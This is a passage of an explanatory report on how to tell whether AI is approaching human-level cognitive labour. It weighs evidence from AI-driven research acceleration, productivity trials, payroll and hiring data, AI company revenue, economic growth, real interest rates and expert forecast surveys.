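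Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others took the opposing view in a joint paper in September 2026. In May, Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also warned that accelerating progress was creating new dangers, and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. These views conflict less with the economists' calculation than they seem to, because Clark's forecast is about automation, and an AI could build its successor without help but still take longer over each generation than the last.

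### What outsiders would need to see

Faster AI progress alone doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. The 2024 acceleration on Epoch AI's index began before coding agents were widely used, and Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Growth in Anthropic's internal version of the index sped up again with Mythos Preview, but the size of the speedup depends on which model starts the new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the rate rose 1.86-fold if the trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it starts with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The post also suggests that Mythos may simply be a larger model. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so higher spending could explain much of the improvement. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration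 that it can attribute to AI.

To separate these causes, outsiders would need figures that the companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how R&D spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The spending figures would show, for instance, whether a laboratory was getting more from its researchers or just buying more chips.

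A randomised trial would be more convincing than a staff poll. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others last year's, with the same computing budget, and compare how long they took to reach a result that outside auditors had chosen beforehand. If the teams with the newer model worked twice as fast, extra chips could not explain the gain. Companies may not want to withhold their best model from half their researchers, but even a trial lasting a few weeks would be better than a poll. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would let them check its automation figures.

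Even if an audit confirmed that AI was speeding up AI research, this could wrongly suggest that AI would soon match people at cognitive labour as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work such as negotiating a contract. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress if AI researchers discovered, say, an algorithm that learned a new job from a few corrections.

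AI might also be close to matching human cognitive labour without noticeably speeding up AI research. Companies might hold back systems that could speed it up, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. After tightening security, OpenAI cut the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in one kind of training by 59% in a week, although other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. AI could also come to match most office workers through ordinary growth in spending and computing power, without ever speeding up its own development much.

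## Productivity and employment

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner, so a machine could do all the cognitive labour on the list without getting a full score.

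According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson then relaxed the test to require only that machines *could* do the jobs, whether or not employers had handed them over, because many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. MIRI suggests setting a vocational exam for each job, but this again raises the problem that an exam made for people may measure something different in a machine. Samples of paid work such as GDPval are closer to Nilsson's test, though they cover single tasks rather than whole jobs.

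Employment statistics measure what employers have done so far, not what AI can do. An employer may keep people whom AI could replace, or lose people for reasons unrelated to AI. Productivity studies measure AI's abilities more directly, though only through how much more a worker gets done with it.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The best-known of these studies, now mainly of historical interest, is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each of the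 246 jobs. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers already knew their code very well, so AI had little to add, and the projects averaged over a million lines, which made it easier for AI to make mistakes. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it wrote. Becker and colleagues say AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

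METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the estimated savings too small. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

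The refusals are some evidence that AI now saves time, but they aren't proof, because the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Any study that relies on workers' own estimates, as many company surveys do, could be wrong in the same way.

### Much more code, few more finished programs

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) avoids self-reports by counting what more than 100,000 developers did on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three, with the level before adoption set at 1.

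| What they counted | Level with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for approval) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage from writing code to releasing a program. Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it and decide when it's ready to release, and more code doesn't make up for a shortage of reviewers. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, where A is the amount of code from AI, H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1,

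output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, and programmers could raise H by spending the hours they save on reviewing. But the formula shows how 17 times as much code can produce so few extra releases.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use of it, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025 across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might help more because nobody has to find customers for it.

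*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines the review bottleneck at a single company, following its developers before and after the company introduced a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

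By these figures, each reviewer still handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. The company accepted AI's changes as often as people's, although AI's were larger. This acceptance rate would be good evidence of quality if people had examined every change, but a company that checks less will also find fewer mistakes. To tell whether AI had replaced the reviewers, we would need to know how often the unreviewed changes later caused faults.

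### Young workers in the payroll records

If AI is replacing workers, payroll records should eventually show it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with GPT-4.

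Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. There is therefore no sign yet of widespread displacement, meaning a fall in demand for human workers because machines do their tasks.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022, but they have only 89. The widely quoted 19% is how far 89 falls below 110, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap is up from 15% in July 2025, and older workers show nothing comparable.

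The gap can be large and still not show up in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A 19% shortfall among that 57% is at most slightly more than 1% of all jobs in these firms.

Employment of young workers fell in the occupations most exposed to AI because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in these occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed at much the same rate in exposed jobs as in others, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

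Some of the details suggest that AI is a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly ask for help. It also fell furthest in the states that use Claude most. The gap remains after removing technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.

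The result also depends on how graduates are accounted for. In a sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap halved to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt educated young workers. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points.

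The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the government's American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. Large firms are over-represented in the ADP sample, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap.

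### Remote work as the other suspect

Working from home spread through office jobs shortly before ChatGPT did, and may explain the lack of junior jobs better than AI does. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Junior workers' share of new hires has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Schindler argue that hiring juniors has become a worse investment because they are harder to supervise remotely and learn less when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues.

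The fall in junior hiring is hard to attribute to AI because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the jobs that AI might affect. Rankings of occupations by suitability for remote work and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and janitors near the bottom. Each ranking alone predicts the fall about equally well. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms which had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar firms.

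The timing also supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. The newsletter also suggests that remote work and AI may work together, because remote work split routine office work into separate digital tasks that a machine could then take over.

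But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in the payroll records, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs narrowed only from 18 points to about 15. They followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI, so they attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler mostly relied on CVs and advertisements, and they defined junior workers by position and work history instead of age. Remote work also doesn't easily explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI even among those that can't be done from home, such as receptionist and bank teller.

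Neither side has ruled out the other's explanation, and both causes probably contribute. Lambert and Schindler's results end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior hires. If AI reduced the hiring of both equally, their measure wouldn't detect it.

Studies that measure who uses AI, rather than whose job is exposed to it, have often found little effect on employment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Lambert and Schindler, linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records. They found hardly any effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that 2024 chatbots weren't replacing Danish workers, but the study doesn't cover agents that arrived later. In surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, close to 50% of US workers were using AI by 2025. Total employment changed little despite this adoption, which suggests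 that most of these workers were using AI for parts of their jobs.

### How employment can point the wrong way

Employment can rise while AI takes over more and more of an occupation. Suppose that people still have to do a share h of the work and AI does the rest for almost nothing, so that the price of the service falls in proportion to h. Let e be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Then

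employment = h^(1 − e),

where employment was 1 before AI arrived. If AI takes over half the work and e is 0.5, employment falls by 29%. If e is 1.5, it rises by 41%, because customers buy so much more at the lower price.

If e is 1.5, employment would more than triple by the time people did only a tenth of the work, then fall to zero once AI could do that last tenth. No real market would follow the formula exactly, since demand for any service runs out eventually. But translators, for example, could be busier than ever a year before AI could replace them entirely, and anyone watching their employment would take this as a sign that their jobs were safe.

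The same arithmetic produces false positives. AI only has to be able to do half of an occupation's work for employment to fall by 29%. Such a fall would suggest that the occupation is starting to disappear, but AI may not be able to do the other half of the work for decades.

Job losses can also have causes other than AI. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. In the same year, a US tax change stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the effect of interest rates by comparing occupations that had reacted differently to past increases, and the gap for young workers hardly changed. Their measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so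 it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weak evidence. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those employees unnecessary, so such an announcement is fairly likely whether or not AI is doing the work. The explanation would be more informative if the company also said which tasks AI had taken over and how many people it had since hired back.

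In the other direction, slow diffusion through firms can hold employment up for years after AI has become able to do a job.

### What replacement would look like

A single measure, such as the employment of young programmers, is consistent with too many explanations. Several measures together can distinguish between these explanations, because each predicts a different combination of results. The table shows roughly what each one predicts for occupations exposed to AI.

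| Explanation | Young workers' jobs | Experienced workers' jobs | Pay | The same firms' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High interest rates | fall | fall, usually less | slows | slows or falls |
| Remote work | fall | hold or rise | changes little | changes little |
| AI does junior tasks and helps senior staff | fall | hold or rise | mixed | rises |
| AI replaces workers in general | fall | fall | falls | holds or rises |
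| *ADP records to June 2026* | *fell* | *no comparable gap* | *similar trend to other jobs* | *not recorded* |

So far, the payroll records are consistent with remote work, AI doing junior tasks, or both, but not with general replacement of workers.

The most informative change would be a fall in both employment and pay among experienced workers. Remote work would be an unlikely explanation, since it should make them more valuable relative to juniors. If fewer people wanted these jobs, employment would fall but pay would rise, so a fall in both means that employers want less of the work from people. Firms rarely cut wages, so lower pay would appear first in bonuses and the salaries of new recruits.

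Job losses suggest that AI is replacing workers only if output rises or holds steady in the same firms. An insurer that halves its claims staff because it has lost half its customers has not replaced anyone. If it handles more claims than before with half the staff, someone or something else is doing the work, but it could be a contractor abroad. Outsourcing can produce the same figures for jobs, pay and output, so researchers would also have to count the hours of contractors and foreign staff.

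Convincing evidence would also have to include how much checking people still do. If an insurer's remaining staff spend their days correcting AI's decisions, AI has changed their jobs but can't do them alone. Less checking isn't enough by itself, because the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reduced it partly to keep up with the volume of code. The errors that customers and auditors find later would also have to stay as rare as they were when people did the work.

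If all this happened in several unrelated occupations, and in countries with different interest rates and remote-work habits, it would be very hard to explain unless AI could do the jobs. AI would then pass a version of Nilsson's test limited to those occupations, in ordinary working conditions and at a price employers were willing to pay.

Evidence from employment would probably come too late to serve as a warning. Suppose AI could do all the work of an occupation, and every firm permanently stopped hiring for it but dismissed nobody. If 15% of the workers left each year, employment would still be at 85% of its original level after one year and 61% after three. If only firms employing a fifth of the workers stopped hiring, and the rest kept their staffing steady, total employment in the occupation would be down by 3% after the first year, which a mild recession could also cause.

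Hiring reacts sooner than employment, so the ADP figures for 22- to 25-year-olds are worth watching. But remote work and high interest rates also affect the hiring of young people most. A better early sign might come from inside companies. An insurer could let AI settle a random sample of its routine claims without human review, and have auditors compare the results with its staff's decisions some months later. If AI did as well at a lower total cost, that would show, before any jobs were lost, that it could do this part of the work.

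## Revenue, economic growth and interest rates

Some people judge AI by how much firms spend on it, because spending shows up early. An insurer that lets AI settle claims pays for it from the first month, long before its payroll shrinks. Others wait for faster economic growth, which would come later, or watch interest rates, which should move earlier because they depend on what lenders and borrowers expect.

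### What firms would pay for a machine that could do the work

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that matched knowledge workers, because they already pay those workers tens of trillions. He says the laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" (10,000 times) too low, and concludes that the models couldn't do the work. He dismisses the usual explanation, that firms adopt new technology slowly, as "cope for missing capabilities".

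His figure was too pessimistic even then. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had nearly tripled in a year, which implies a rate of about $14 billion a year in autumn 2025. The table compares these rates with the low and high ends of "tens of trillions".

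| | Late 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, yearly rate | about $14 billion | $40 billion |
| Anthropic, yearly rate | $9 billion | $68 billion |
| Together | $23 billion | $108 billion |
| Shortfall if knowledge workers earn $10 trillion | 430-fold | 90-fold |
| Shortfall if they earn $50 trillion | 2,200-fold | 460-fold |

The gap in December 2025 was therefore closer to three orders of magnitude than four, and it has since shrunk nearly fivefold. The table also leaves out Google and every other seller of AI. Patel expected laboratories to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the two in the table have already passed $100 billion a year. By that measure, the models have become useful faster than he expected, but a 90-fold shortfall still needs explaining.

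### Why low revenue may not mean low ability

Revenue depends on more than what AI can do. As a rough guide,

revenue = wages × share of the work AI can do × share of that work firms hand over × AI's price as a share of the wage.

If the wage bill is $30 trillion, AI can do 2% of the work, firms hand over 60% of that work, and AI costs 30% of the wage, AI revenue is $108 billion. Revenue is also $108 billion if AI can do 60% of the work, firms hand over 6% of that, and AI costs 10% of the wage. To infer AI's ability from its revenue, Patel has to show that neither the share of work firms hand over nor the price of AI relative to wages is tiny.

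Competition is one reason the price might be low. If three laboratories can all review a contract that a lawyer would review for $500, they will undercut one another and the client will keep most of the $500. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that cheaper new models and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in one quarter. But prices haven't fallen to cost. Wiblin estimates that in May 2026 Anthropic was charging more than twice what it cost to answer a prompt.

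Computing power is also scarce, which limits how much work laboratories can sell. The price of a given amount of computing had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but the rent on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the first half of 2026, according to Wiblin. In its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic says it competes for computing power with much richer companies. Scarcity explains why firms can't buy unlimited amounts of AI, but not why they pay so little for what they get. If a few chips could replace a lawyer, firms would bid up the rent on those chips towards a lawyer's pay, but the recent rise only took the H100's rent slightly above its level of two years earlier.

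The third reply is that firms reorganise slowly. Patel answers by citing the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled immigrants fit into the economy at once and that AGI could too. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. The company could also copy a model it already trusted, whereas it can't be sure how well a new employee will work out.

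This is a good answer to anyone who says that AI already equals office workers in every respect and that only habit keeps firms from using it. It works less well for an AI that can do four-fifths of each job. An immigrant accountant takes over the whole job, but a firm that buys such an AI must decide who will do the remaining fifth, and perhaps who will sign the accounts.

Programming supports Patel's argument better than immigration does. AI agents became able to handle substantial projects at the end of 2025, and customers adopted them within months. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026. If firms can adopt AI that quickly when it works, low spending in other professions is some evidence that it doesn't yet work well enough there. However, regulation and scattered records could also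 make an accountancy firm slower to adopt AI than a software company.

### A few very fast months

Current revenue is weak evidence about what AI will do in two years. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, and few people would have predicted that from the 2025 figure.

Extending the recent trend is also unreliable. In July 2026 Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would have matched current world GDP in early 2028. Wiblin offered this as a naive extrapolation, and growth slowed in the next quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* gives the company's growth as 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter,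 the same calculation gives mid-2031, so one quarter's results moved the date by more than three years.

Anthropic calculates its yearly revenue rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, so one busy month inflates the figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. By Ehsan's calculation, the rate rose 14% in October, which compounds to 48% over three months, so growth had only held steady. Anthropic warns investors that growth in this rate will slow, possibly sharply.

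The supply of chips also limits revenue growth. Wiblin says the world's available computing power triples each year. A laboratory's revenue can grow faster than that only if it earns more from each chip or gets a larger share of them. Anthropic did earn more from each chip, as its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, but a margin cannot exceed 100%. It made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on buying computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts.

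### Ten per cent growth

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Patel in February 2025 that company announcements of AGI were meaningless and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. In the same interview he mentioned 5% growth after inflation for rich countries, so his test is less exact than the usual quotation suggests.

AI could do all cognitive labour without raising economic growth to 10%. Suppose that desk workers' pay makes up 30% of an economy's costs, that AI takes over all their work at no cost, and that the people it replaces become equally productive elsewhere. The economy could then produce about 43% more (1 ÷ 0.7). Spread over ten years, that gain would add 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 2% to under 6%. Growth would get close to 10% only if AI took over all the work in five years, and it would then fall back. Staying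 at 10% would require AI to speed up science as well, or to run robots that do physical work. Nadella's 10% benchmark is therefore more a test of transformative AI than of AI that matches office workers.

Growth also lags behind the technology that produces it. American factories had electric motors in the 1890s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

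Rapid growth can have other causes. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades without AI. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not they prove useful, and the largest technology companies' investment is now about 2% of US GDP a year, according to Roytburg.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before explosive growth. He reasoned that if machines could easily replace labour, firms would accumulate more and more of them. Productivity growth would accelerate, and the owners of capital would receive a rising share of national income, eventually nearly all of it. For growth to keep accelerating, customers would also have to spend a rising share of their money on the things that computers make cheaply. If they spent it instead on services such as haircuts and nursing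 care, where productivity grows slowly, those industries would hold back overall growth. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's data predate large language models, so someone would have to repeat the tests. The income test could give a useful early sign, because capital's share of income can rise while growth is still ordinary. But it can also rise because companies face less competition or because unions lose members.

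Growth of 10% would be far outside recent experience. Even the dot-com boom only raised US productivity growth from roughly 1.5% a year to 3%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he expects the next five years to be like that boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard". If he means twice the boost, growth would rise by about three percentage points. In a survey he helped to run, which covered groups from the general public to AI researchers, most expected AI to add only about half a point.

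### Why an expected boom would raise interest rates

Long-term interest rates should respond as soon as people expect a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to work out what investors believe about AI. Their argument rests on a standard equation:

r = ρ + γg.

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
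- ρ (rho) measures impatience, or how much people prefer a dollar's worth of spending now to the same spending next year.
- g is the yearly growth that people expect in their spending.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone with 10% more to spend values an extra dollar about 10% less.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. If γ, which measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points to the real interest rate. If γ is 2, the same rise adds sixteen. The prospect of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 3% yearly chance of extinction would add about three points.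 High rates therefore can't show whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction.

The effect is much smaller if investors are unsure. If they were certain that growth would jump to 10% in three years, the yearly yield on a ten-year bond would rise by 5.6 percentage points, because rates would be eight points higher in seven of the ten years. If they thought this had a 20% chance, the yield would rise by only about 0.9 points. Ordinary interest rates can therefore rule out that investors are confident transformative AI is near, but not that they think it might be.

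### Where real rates stand

Investors can read r directly from the yields of US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. On 23 November 2026, ten-year bonds of this kind yielded 2.78% and thirty-year bonds 3.19% (*US-Anleihen* (2026)). Four days earlier, the Treasury had sold ten-year bonds of this kind at 2.9%, the highest yield at such an auction since 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026)). The record is 4.41%, from January 2000.

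*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a low thirty-year real interest rate, 1.6% in May 2023, as evidence against AGI. That evidence is now weaker. Halperin estimates that real rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that investors' inflation expectations explain little of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026.

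Halperin still doesn't read the rise as a forecast of transformative AI. Growth of 10% would mean real rates near 10%, and they are far lower. He attributes part of the rise to technology companies borrowing for their huge investments, in competition with other borrowers. Rates were also unusually low in 2021. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the equation gives a real rate of 3%, about the current level.

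He also cites the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. Halperin thinks this would suggest that the new models disappointed investors. But the fall is small. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 points in ten days in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). And because the equation includes both danger and growth, yields could also fall if a release made investors less afraid.

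### Why share prices are harder to read

It is hard to tell from AI companies' share prices whether investors expect AI to do most office work. Halperin calls shares "a giant pain in the butt" because they reflect so many things at once. For example, on the first trading day after Huang declared that AGI had arrived, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15% while Nvidia fell 2%.

Higher interest rates also make future profits worth less today. A company that will earn $100 billion a year indefinitely is worth $2 trillion at a real rate of 5%, but $1 trillion at 10%. If rates rose that much, AGI would have to double the company's expected profits to keep its share price the same. Competition might prevent that, and Halperin suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are much less profitable than Google.

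When he said this in September, neither laboratory had a share price. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). By the arithmetic above, this would be a fair price for profits of $100 billion a year, about what Microsoft earned in 2025. Investors could reach that valuation without expecting AI to replace office workers in general.

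### Whether bond investors would know

Chow and colleagues accept that low interest rates could mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that investors are badly wrong about it. Investors have missed large changes before. US shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, weeks after China locked down Wuhan.

In an efficient market, someone who saw the mistake would bet against long-term bonds until prices corrected. But a fund manager who makes this bet profits only when other investors change their minds. If that takes six years, her clients will probably have left after two. The bet is also less attractive because her winnings would matter less to her if AI made everyone rich, and she couldn't collect them if it killed everyone. Few people have both the money and the patience for such a bet, so mistaken prices could last.

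The link between growth and rates may also be weaker than the equation suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. People would have less reason to save if growth brought only more of what they already buy, but they might save hard for a treatment that added twenty healthy years to their lives, which would push rates down. People who expect AI to take their jobs would also save more, even if the economy were about to boom.

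Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, the people who are richest when transformative AI arrives control the most AI labour, so competition for wealth raises interest rates substantially beforehand. If he's right, today's rates are stronger evidence against an imminent transformation than the simple equation implies.

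Other forces can also hide or mimic the effect of AI on real yields. US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and in November investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December, which pushes real yields up for reasons unrelated to AI. Ten-year real yields rose by about one point over the year. They would have risen by nearly the same amount if investors had put a 20% probability on imminent explosive growth. Without AI, it would be much harder to explain a rise of five points in several countries at once, while central banks were cutting rates and governments and companies were borrowing no more than usual.

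## Forecasts, bets and criteria agreed in advance

Bond yields are only indirect evidence of what investors expect from AI. Researchers also survey people directly, and a few people have bet money on conditions they wrote down years in advance. Expert forecasts are useful evidence if experts give earlier dates when AI really is closer. But the dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question.

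### Asking the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a chance of 80% and the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

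The median answer of 2050 makes AGI look closer than these experts think it is, because they gave that year assuming the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement at 80% before 2100 and at half that, 40%, by 2050.

The question is also about what panelists will say, and the reaction to Astra showed that people can agree on a system's test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Panelists could therefore take years after AGI is built to agree that it exists. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. Someone who answers 30% for "rapid" may think there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it, or may be certain that 30% of the panel will. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported the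 answers as probabilities of each outcome. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected both its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

Wording made an even bigger difference in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the first date had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and occupations is much larger than that shift, so readers need to know which question a quoted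 date answers.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have predicted AI milestones both far too early and far too late. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2014 a journalist at *Wired* asked when computers would beat the best people at Go. AI researchers tended to say about ten years and professional players about twenty, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, but it happened in under two. People remember these cases because the errors were large, so we can't use them to judge how far off a typical forecast is.

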